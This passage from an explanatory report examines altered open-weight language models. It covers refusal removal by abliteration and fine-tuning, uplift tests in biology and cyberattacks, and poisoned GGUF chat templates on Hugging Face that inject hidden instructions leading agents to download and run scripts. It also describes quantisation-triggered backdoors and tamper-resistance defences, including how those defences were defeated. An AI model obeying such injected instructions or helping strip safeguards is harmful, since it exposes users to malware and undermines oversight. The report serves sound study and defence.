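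Removal by fine-tuning usually lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while abliteration made little difference. This drop did not appear in the multiple-choice scores.

The safety gap also differs from marginal uplift, because it compares an altered model only with its own original and leaves out search engines, books and other models. A dangerous model released without safeguards would have a gap of zero, since there would be none to remove. A large gap shows that the safeguards had been blocking information, but not that the information was hard to get elsewhere.

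### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

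They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging the model's general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking challenges, with a computer terminal and a browser.

In biology, the trained model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

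The hacking version barely improved. Removing refusals did not help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Many of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. In simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model fell short of the company's "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

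This test was far more demanding than counting refusals, and few hobbyists could match the resources behind it. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data or better scaffolds might have improved the model's performance. On the other hand, they did not give competing open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

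Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in judging each release only by the risk it adds. Ten successive releases, each slightly better than the last, could together increase risk a lot even though no single developer added much. They therefore recommend looking at absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct test of uplift in biology took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

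The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people in the chatbot group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The estimated ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

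The chatbot group did better, however, on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The chatbot group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

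A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial and the range includes no benefit. Together, the results suggest that chatbots helped people get further but did not reliably help them finish.

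The chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested wrong sequences and materials for a DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People in the chatbot group found the chatbots less helpful by the end than in the second week.

Participants in the trial used leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off, not altered open-weight models. These are still a reasonable stand-in for a capable altered model, because both lack the outer safeguards of a normal service. Open-weight models of the time would probably have helped less.

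The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can score high on biology questions without making a novice competent in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because models have improved and people have had more practice using them. It also tested novices working alone, and the results might differ for trained biologists or for a group that can divide the work.

### Cyberattacks and the lag behind closed models

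Cybersecurity is different because a model with the right tools can carry out much of an attack itself. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 computers that takes 32 steps to attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven out of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks, averaged 11 steps.

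On a separate test of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models did so 20 times on average. The evaluators had switched off those models' outer safeguards, so the test compares the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

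K3 completed only one attack, but UK AISI and CAISI still concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and had already given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure that an attack route existed. A real network might therefore be much harder to attack.

K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so removing its refusals would have added little to its willingness to help with these tasks. The official version already helps attackers, and the developer loses control of it once the weights are public. These are bigger concerns than someone altering a well-guarded model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

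The longer open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the longer defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

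The lag may not keep shrinking. AISI says it cannot predict from its result how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the lag may be slightly shorter than it measured. AISI tested only cybersecurity, so these findings do not apply to biology.

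Safeguards made little difference in these tests either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but retrying a few times was enough to get past the refusals. Cost was also not a major barrier. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude model.

An altered version can follow an official release quickly, as Abliteration.ai's version of GLM-5.3 did. When a new cyber ability first appears in a closed model, it is therefore likely to take much longer for an open-weight model to match it than for someone to then remove the open-weight model's refusals.

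## What risks do people take when they run an altered model?

An altered model can harm the person who runs it, because the file may contain malware or the alteration may have changed the model's behaviour in ways its maker never mentioned. Malware is rare, but thieves can use it to steal passwords and savings. Undisclosed changes in behaviour are probably much more common, and they are harder to notice.

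### Instructions inside a model file

Some older model formats let a file run code as soon as someone loads it. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, traditionally saves them with pickle, a Python module that can execute commands hidden in the file. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes such files on Hugging Face that downloaded remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a victim's computer.

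Hugging Face scans for such files, but attackers have got past the scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that apparently stayed on the site for more than eight months. ReversingLabs, the security company that found them, thinks the scanner missed them because their makers used an unusual compression format.

Altered language models usually come in a newer format, GGUF, which people mostly use for quantised copies. Loading a GGUF file does not normally run code from it, but besides the weights, the file usually includes a chat template, a small program that assembles the text the model reads before each reply. The template normally puts the system prompt first, labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, and marks where the next reply should start.

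An attacker can rewrite the template to add instructions that act like a system prompt but never appear in the chat window. The template can also add these instructions only when certain words come up, so a few trial questions may reveal nothing.

Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells tools for detecting these files, demonstrated the technique in July 2025. It also found that a model's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. The company had warned platforms including Hugging Face, but they did not consider this a vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet models.

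Whoever controls a repository can also replace its files at any time, so a model that was safe when people first tried and recommended it may be malicious when others download it a week later.

### Five malicious models among three million

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, a security researcher who runs a project named Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The uploaders had advertised all five as uncensored or abliterated.

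According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), two of the models contained a Windows trojan and accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. The uploader had attached the trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that the usual programs for running models never read, so the models worked normally. The chat templates were clean when the models went online on 22 and 24 November.

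On 26 November the uploader replaced the templates. The new ones instructed the model to start every reply with a line of code. If a user pasted that line into a Windows command window, it would extract and start the trojan. The trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam. It also targeted two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

People who downloaded these models before 26 November therefore have the trojan but not the instruction that would lead them to start it. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, wrongly describes the early files as completely clean.

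The account behind the two models was new and had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release. One infected model's title included the name of a prolific maker of abliterated models, which may have made the model look familiar.

The other three models targeted agents and contained no trojan. When a user's message included a common two-word phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

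The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that a count of downloads is not a count of people. Downloading or loading a model did not by itself infect anyone. The trojan could infect a computer only if a user pasted in the command, and the other attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run scripts. Nobody knows how many computers were infected, and the number could be very small.

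Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). This did not remove copies already on people's computers. KIberblick also found one of the malicious files still available on another platform, with 173 downloads, and confirmed the match using the file's hash, a digital fingerprint.

Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. The risk is higher for people who choose altered models, because the attackers used that label as bait. If Hugging Face had roughly 12,000 altered models and compressed copies, as 10a Labs' March count suggests, five would be about one in 2,400. Both figures could be too low, because a scan for suspicious templates and hidden data cannot find harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

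### A fake release at the top of the charts

Attackers can reach people who download models without altering a model. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, an open-weight model from OpenAI for removing personal information from text. Its creator had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script that came with the model. On Windows, the script fetched and ran a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

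HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake. It is weaker evidence about the downloads, though anyone who faked the likes had an obvious reason to fake the downloads as well. The number of real victims is unknown in this case too.

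The script got its commands from a separate web page, so the attackers could change what it did without touching the repository. HiddenLayer found six more repositories, all under one other account, with a nearly identical script. One was named as an uncensored model, while others used the names of well-known model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

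### What abliteration changes besides refusal

Even a clean file may not contain the model users expect. Makers of abliterated models often present them as the original without its refusals, and standard tests of knowledge mostly support that description. In June 2026, an independent tester compared the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with an abliterated copy that had been downloaded about 216,000 times. The copy scored 83.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the original scored 84.4%, a difference that could be noise.

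The loss was larger on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods. The copy picked the true answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the original. A second way of scoring the test showed a drop of almost seven points. Both drops were bigger than those in the largest models that Arditi and colleagues edited. The copy's maker called the method a crude proof of concept, so part of the loss may come from careless editing rather than abliteration itself. These results come from one test of one model, though many people were using that model.

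*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft by a single independent researcher, examines whether abliteration changes how a model makes decisions. It compares official versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with abliterated versions, both made by the same person. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read reports and a debate about a company, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. It also gave its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision.

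Each model made a decision five times for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall. The original models never refused, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | 12.2 percentage points more | 7.4 percentage points more |
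| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.008 lower | 0.109 higher |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |

Given the same evidence, both abliterated models were more optimistic than their originals, both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. This is the most reliable result because Fafuła wrote down the prediction before collecting the data. None of the models predicted prices well, so the extra optimism did not reflect better judgement.

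After abliteration, Qwen's and Gemma's stated confidence moved in opposite directions, but Qwen's shift was more than thirteen times as large. Gemma's was less than a hundredth of the scale. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less did rise from 16% to 30%, though Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data. The safer conclusion is that abliteration can change stated confidence a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model.

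The cause is unclear. The direction that people remove may also encode something like general caution, which would fit the earlier evidence that it encodes more than refusal. Fafuła doubts that the models had become less inhibited, because he would then expect both to become more confident. But he did not test random edits of the same size, so the shifts might come from any disturbance to the weights. He also used only one task, in Polish, and models altered by one maker. He acknowledges that the optimism may be a general positivity that has little to do with shares.

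### When the model can act

An overoptimistic answer is riskier from an agent than in a chat, where the user can ignore it. An agent may act on the answer by sending a message, changing a file or spending money before anyone has read it. Small shifts in judgement can also build up over a long task, because each step depends on the ones before it.

Stated confidence is a poor safeguard when running an altered model. Suppose a business lets its agent act alone when the agent reports confidence above a threshold, and has a person check the rest. If the business replaced the original Qwen3 with the abliterated version, more decisions might clear the threshold, although Fafuła found no sign that they were any better. The abliterated Gemma, by contrast, reported slightly less confidence than the original, but was about as consistent when given the same decision again. Fafuła only collected predictions,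 so nobody yet knows whether similar shifts appear when an agent handles email or files.

Agents also make a poisoned template more dangerous. A chat program without tools can only display a malicious command, but an agent with the right permissions can run it. An abliterated model might be more likely to do so because its refusals have been removed, though neither Düzgün nor Fafuła tested this. ThreatRoundup advises people to let a local agent run commands only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards, and not on a machine that holds their real accounts. This limits what malware can reach, but it does not protect an email account that the user has connected to the agent.

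### What users can check

Users can start by checking where a file came from. KIberblick recommends following links from the original developer's website and, for copies made by other people, checking how long the account has been active and whether its owner explains how they made the file. A familiar model name proves little, since anyone can put it in a title, and HiddenLayer's case shows why download counts and likes also prove little. Users also have to trust whoever altered the model.

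Recording a file's exact version and hash protects against later replacement, such as the template change on 26 November. But a matching hash only shows that the file hasn't changed, so it doesn't protect against a file that was malicious from the start.

Automatic scans miss a lot. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scanner only checks files smaller than 2 gigabytes, and even a quantised model with seven billion weights is usually larger. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the November models. In another case, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a malicious file in an old format that the site's scanners could not read properly. The scans either reported "No issue" or were still pending.

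Düzgün has released a free scanner that looks for suspicious templates and data hidden after the weights. It can also rebuild a clean file without changing the weights. KIberblick had not tested the tool and suggested reading its code before using it. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that anyone who reads a chat template can spot added conditions. Users need to read the template in the downloaded file, not the one on the web page. Some programs let them replace it with a template they trust.

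None of these checks shows how the weights have changed. To find out, users can give the altered model and the original the same prompts, preferably from the work they want it to do, because a general knowledge test would have missed most of what Fafuła found. Everything else in the comparison also has to stay the same. In Fafuła's first run, the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, and he had to repeat all 5,400 decisions with the right template. An earlier pilot used copies quantised with different tools and suggested that abliteration removed low-confidence answers, but in the clean comparison the abliterated Gemma gave more of them.

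Quantisation can also hide deliberate tampering. It rounds a model's weights, so slightly different weights can end up with the same value. For example, 0.37 and 0.43 both become 0.4 when rounded to one decimal place. An attacker can therefore adjust the full-precision weights without changing the quantised ones, and build a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone quantises it. *Mind the Gap* demonstrated this on three language models and nine types of GGUF quantisation. In one test, the rate of insecure code differed by 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantised versions. Users therefore need to test the quantised file they plan to run, though their tests may miss the prompts that trigger the harmful behaviour.

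## Can a model be built to resist alteration?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change any of them, so a developer cannot make alteration impossible. A defence can make safeguards harder to remove, or it can reduce the amount of dangerous knowledge an attacker can recover. Most research has tried to make safeguards harder to remove, and the resulting defences have mostly failed when other researchers tested them.

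### What counts as resistance

How well a model resists alteration depends on the attacker's data, computing power and skill. An attacker may have anything from ten harmful examples and a few minutes on a rented graphics card to a large library of specialist text, weeks of computing time and the expertise to work out why an attack failed. A defence doesn't need to stop someone who has the resources to train a comparable model from scratch, since that person doesn't need the original.

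In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare evaluating a model's resistance to alteration with rating safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover an expert who has an hour or better tools. A claim that a model resists alteration should be just as specific about the attacks it covers.

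The model also has to stay useful. A developer could defeat every attack by replacing the weights with random numbers, but the model would then be useless. An attacker likewise gains little from a model that never refuses but can no longer answer well.

Some defences control the fine-tuning process or repair a model afterwards. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues point out in *TamperBench* (2026) that these defences suit companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. For an open-weight model, the developer has to build in the defence before publishing the weights.

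### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They began with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, for instance, they trained the model so that text about weapons produced random-looking internal activations. They then strengthened the safeguard with two nested loops:

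1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring the dangerous behaviour back.
2. The training program measures how well the attack worked.
3. In the outer loop, the program adjusts the original weights so that such an attack would work less well, while preserving the model's performance on harmless text.

For restricting knowledge, they repeated the outer loop 750 times with varied attacks. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimise

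λ₁ × average of D(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × K(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. D is high when the attacked copy does well at the dangerous task. K is high when the defended model predicts harmless text badly or its internal activations on that text have changed a lot from their original values. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

TAR treats the attack as adding a fixed shift Δ to the original weights θ, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the copy 64 steps later would be impractical. It works out which change would make the attacked copy worse at the dangerous task, then applies that change to the original.

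The choice of D mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps and then fell again. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its probability as evenly as possible over all possible next tokens.

TAR was tested on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%. The biosecurity version was attacked in 26 ways and the other two versions in 24, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning.

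| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge, no defence to TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% to 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% to 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% to 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR was far more resistant than any earlier method, but it also reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Most developers would hesitate to release a model that had lost that much.

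TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded about 64% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's score on a conversation test also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What happened when the attacks varied

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the public biosecurity version of TAR, using the original code. The first paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third recovered only part of the knowledge. Qi's team ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change the chance elements of training. In the most successful run of each attack, the model scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

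An attacker can try several times and keep the best result. If an attack worked one time in five, five independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Average results can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is. An early version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. That version claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the revised one claims hundreds of steps.

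Part of TAR's strength apparently came from making the start of an attack unstable. In the attacks that failed, the first few updates were so large that they seem to have damaged the model. When Qi's team kept the early updates small, the attack worked much more consistently. Tamirisa's team had chosen its measure of success to avoid a defence that worked only in the first few steps, but the public model still seems to have relied on that kind of defence. The team had also acknowledged in the original paper that TAR was less reliable against adapters.

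TAR had not erased the knowledge either. The model's biosecurity score largely recovered after training on text chosen to exclude the material that TAR was supposed to remove. That text could not have taught the model the missing facts, so they must still have been in the weights. Testers also raised an earlier public version's score from about 25% to over 45% without any training, by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

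Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activations on harmful material towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi's team shuffled the training examples and repeated the attack five times, the most successful runs at two of the three training speeds made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Training on just 100 harmless examples also restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions.

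Some attacks on TAR remained unreliable, so the defence could still slow down an inexperienced attacker. But a determined attacker would probably change the settings after a failure, and the original evaluations did not include enough variations to represent that.

#### A broader test

Hossain and colleagues built a common set of tests to make such comparisons fairer. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to whether the answers were compliant, specific and convincing. To exclude attacks that wrecked the model, they counted a result only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%.

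At least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 in each of the 21 models. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had specially defended, one of them with TAR. The strongest attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak.

This is stronger evidence than a developer's own evaluation, because the researchers searched for the worst case and applied the same rules to every model. It doesn't show that every attack beat every defence, but an attacker needs only one that works. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found the same gap between claims and outside tests. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in other teams' tests was several hundred.

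### Defences against abliteration

A defence against fine-tuning may do little against someone who edits the weights directly. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, using TAR and SEAM, a "self-destructing" defence. SEAM arranges the weights so that changes that make the model better at harmful tasks also make it worse at harmless ones. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples should therefore damage its general ability.

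Abliteration needs no fine-tuning, so it doesn't trigger this damage. On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the compliance of a SEAM-defended Llama 3.1 model from 2% to 73%. Compliance rose from 13% to 85% for an ordinary Llama 3.1 and from 5% to 26% for the TAR version.

These figures come from trying up to 96 edits per model and counting a request as successful if any edit worked. Someone who publishes an abliterated model normally has to choose one. With one edit chosen in advance, compliance was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR.

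However, TAR's apparent strength is hard to judge. In a separate experiment on the same Llama model and requests, Kuo and colleagues report 83% compliance after abliteration. The TAR model had also lost much of its usefulness before anyone attacked it, scoring 47.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

#### Simulating the edit

One response, Kuo and colleagues' abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), includes abliteration in the simulated attacks. At each step, the program calculates the refusal direction in every layer, identifies the one whose removal makes harmful answers most likely, and removes it from a copy of the model. It then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy is less likely to give those answers.

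The researchers tried ART alone and on top of other defences:

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Compliance after fine-tuning | Compliance after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART made abliteration less effective but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, though the altered model still answered between two fifths and two thirds of harmful requests. In a smaller Gemma model with no other defence, ART cut compliance after abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests. These are the developers' own results. Attackers who know about ART may find an edit that works better against it.

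Another idea is to spread refusal across many internal features, so that removing one direction leaves the rest intact. Ordinary chat models already have several refusal directions and are still easy to abliterate, so this would help only if the features could work independently. ReFAT, a defence that removes the refusal direction during training, should in principle push a model towards other ways of refusing. At least one attack defeated it in Hossain's tests of five defences, though that attack may not have been abliteration.

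Even a model that resisted both fine-tuning and abliteration might not be safe on a user's own computer. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that researchers have defined tamper resistance too narrowly, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far less effort. Kuo's team tried one of the simplest methods, writing the first few words of the model's reply. This raised compliance from 13% to 20% in the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, and from 15% to 30% in a 1-billion-parameter version.

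### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these attacks on refusals rely on knowledge that the model gained in pretraining. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust defence will have to remove that knowledge. TAR's results suggest that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it, because knowledge that seems to be gone can be merely suppressed.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes acting earlier, by filtering the documents used for pretraining. To limit what a model knows about biological weapons, for example, a developer can leave out specialist texts on the subject. Users can still remove the finished model's refusals, but its answers on that subject should be worse because it never learned the material.

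Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by its compliance. Refusal training lowers only compliance, which an attacker can easily raise again. Filtering lowers accuracy, which an attacker can't raise without the missing information. They would have to find suitable texts, train the model on them and have some way of telling whether its answers had become correct.

A simpler way around filtering is to put the missing information in the prompt. A model that has never learned a procedure may still be able to explain or adapt one that a user pastes in, and a scaffold with web search could fetch the information automatically. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find or the user wouldn't know what to look for, and much less when the difficulty is in understanding a document the user already has.

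Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so a developer who removes too little may have to train the model again to correct the mistake properly. Removing too much may make the model worse at legitimate biology or chemistry. Filtering also has no effect on models that people have already downloaded.

Less independent evidence exists on how well filtering withstands attack than on how well refusal training does. Hossain's tests can be used on filtered models, but the published comparison focused on refusals, so the poor results it reported for other defences don't show that filtering fails.

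### Detecting altered models

Detection may warn a company that is about to use an altered model, though it cannot stop anyone from altering one. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for changes in a model's internal activity. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model on a powerful graphics processor, much less time than running a full set of harmful test requests.

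The scanner gives the model 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three safety-related concepts. In one pair, for instance, the harmful prompt asks about making a weapon and the harmless one about making a birdhouse. It then measures how far apart the two groups are along the direction that separates them:

separation = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts) ÷ typical spread within each group

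Models with intact safety training usually have a large separation. The scanner passes models with a separation above 3.5, warns between 2 and 3.5, and treats anything lower as critical. If a clean copy of the original model is available, a second check compares the separating directions in the two models.

Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models, including official chat models, pretrained models and variants that people had abliterated or fine-tuned to remove refusals. Each model was judged against thresholds calculated from the other 13, so its own result couldn't affect them. The scanner put 10 of the 14 (71%) in the expected category. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

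Two of the four errors were altered models that passed even though they complied with nearly every harmful request. One was an abliterated Gemma model in which harmful and harmless prompts remained well separated. The other was a fine-tuned Llama variant whose separation and direction both looked normal, so neither check detected the change.

Messenger says the second check catches the Gemma model, but the reported numbers don't clearly support this. The check requires a similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation below 20%. The model's averages, 0.83 and about 15%, would pass. But its similarity fell to 0.70 in some layers, so the result may depend on which layer the scanner uses.

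In the third error, the scanner classed an official Mistral chat model as critical. The alert was useful because the model complied with 95% of the harmful requests, but nobody had altered it. The scanner seems to detect weak safety training, whatever the cause, and an alert does not prove tampering. The last error was milder. The scanner classed an abliterated Llama model as critical when the expected result was a warning.

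The measurements were also imprecise. In 26 of 42 cases, the uncertainty range crossed the line between a pass and a warning. Messenger recommends using the scanner for quick screening and then testing how the model behaves. A company could do this before installing a downloaded model. The scanner would be less useful against someone who wants to evade it, because it is public, so the maker of an altered model can run it before publishing.

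### Matching the defence to the threat

Training against simulated attacks may be most useful for reducing accidental damage to a model's safeguards, because people who fine-tune a model for customer support, for example, are not searching for settings that break them. Developers would still have to test separately whether the safeguards survive ordinary fine-tuning, since RepNoise lost much of its protection after harmless training.

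These defences may also discourage casual attempts to remove refusals, but that matters less when people share the results. If a defence stops 99 people and the hundredth publishes an altered model, the other 99 can download it. A small number of accounts run by experienced users already produce a large share of altered models. Developers should therefore judge a defence by the skill of the people most likely to publish a working version, who may be much more skilled than the average user.

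Data filtering is better suited to rare technical knowledge, especially about biological and chemical weapons. A developer can try to identify and remove the specialist material, which most users will never miss. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing software. Removing everything that might help an attacker would make the model worse at programming.

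Leaving certain pictures out of an image model's training data may make some abusive images harder to produce. It does little to protect a particular person, because someone with a few photographs of that person can add their likeness later with an adapter.

Filtering is least promising against fraud and harassment, which mostly need ordinary skills. A phishing email uses the same polite, clear language as a real message from a bank, so a model that can write the real message can also write the phishing email.

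## What can developers, hosts and governments do after release?

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Developers, hosts and governments can still make altered models harder to find, riskier to sell or illegal to make, but each can reach only some of the people involved.

### What developers can reach

Open weights usually come with a licence, and many developers add an acceptable use policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes these policies as rules about what users may not generate and where they may not use a model. A developer could in principle sue someone who breaks the rules, but that threat is much less of a deterrent to an anonymous hobbyist than to a company with an address and customers.

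Public enforcement seems to be rare, and one of the clearest examples came from a host, not a developer. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software behind one of them, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. The company did not apply these terms consistently, since similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed online.

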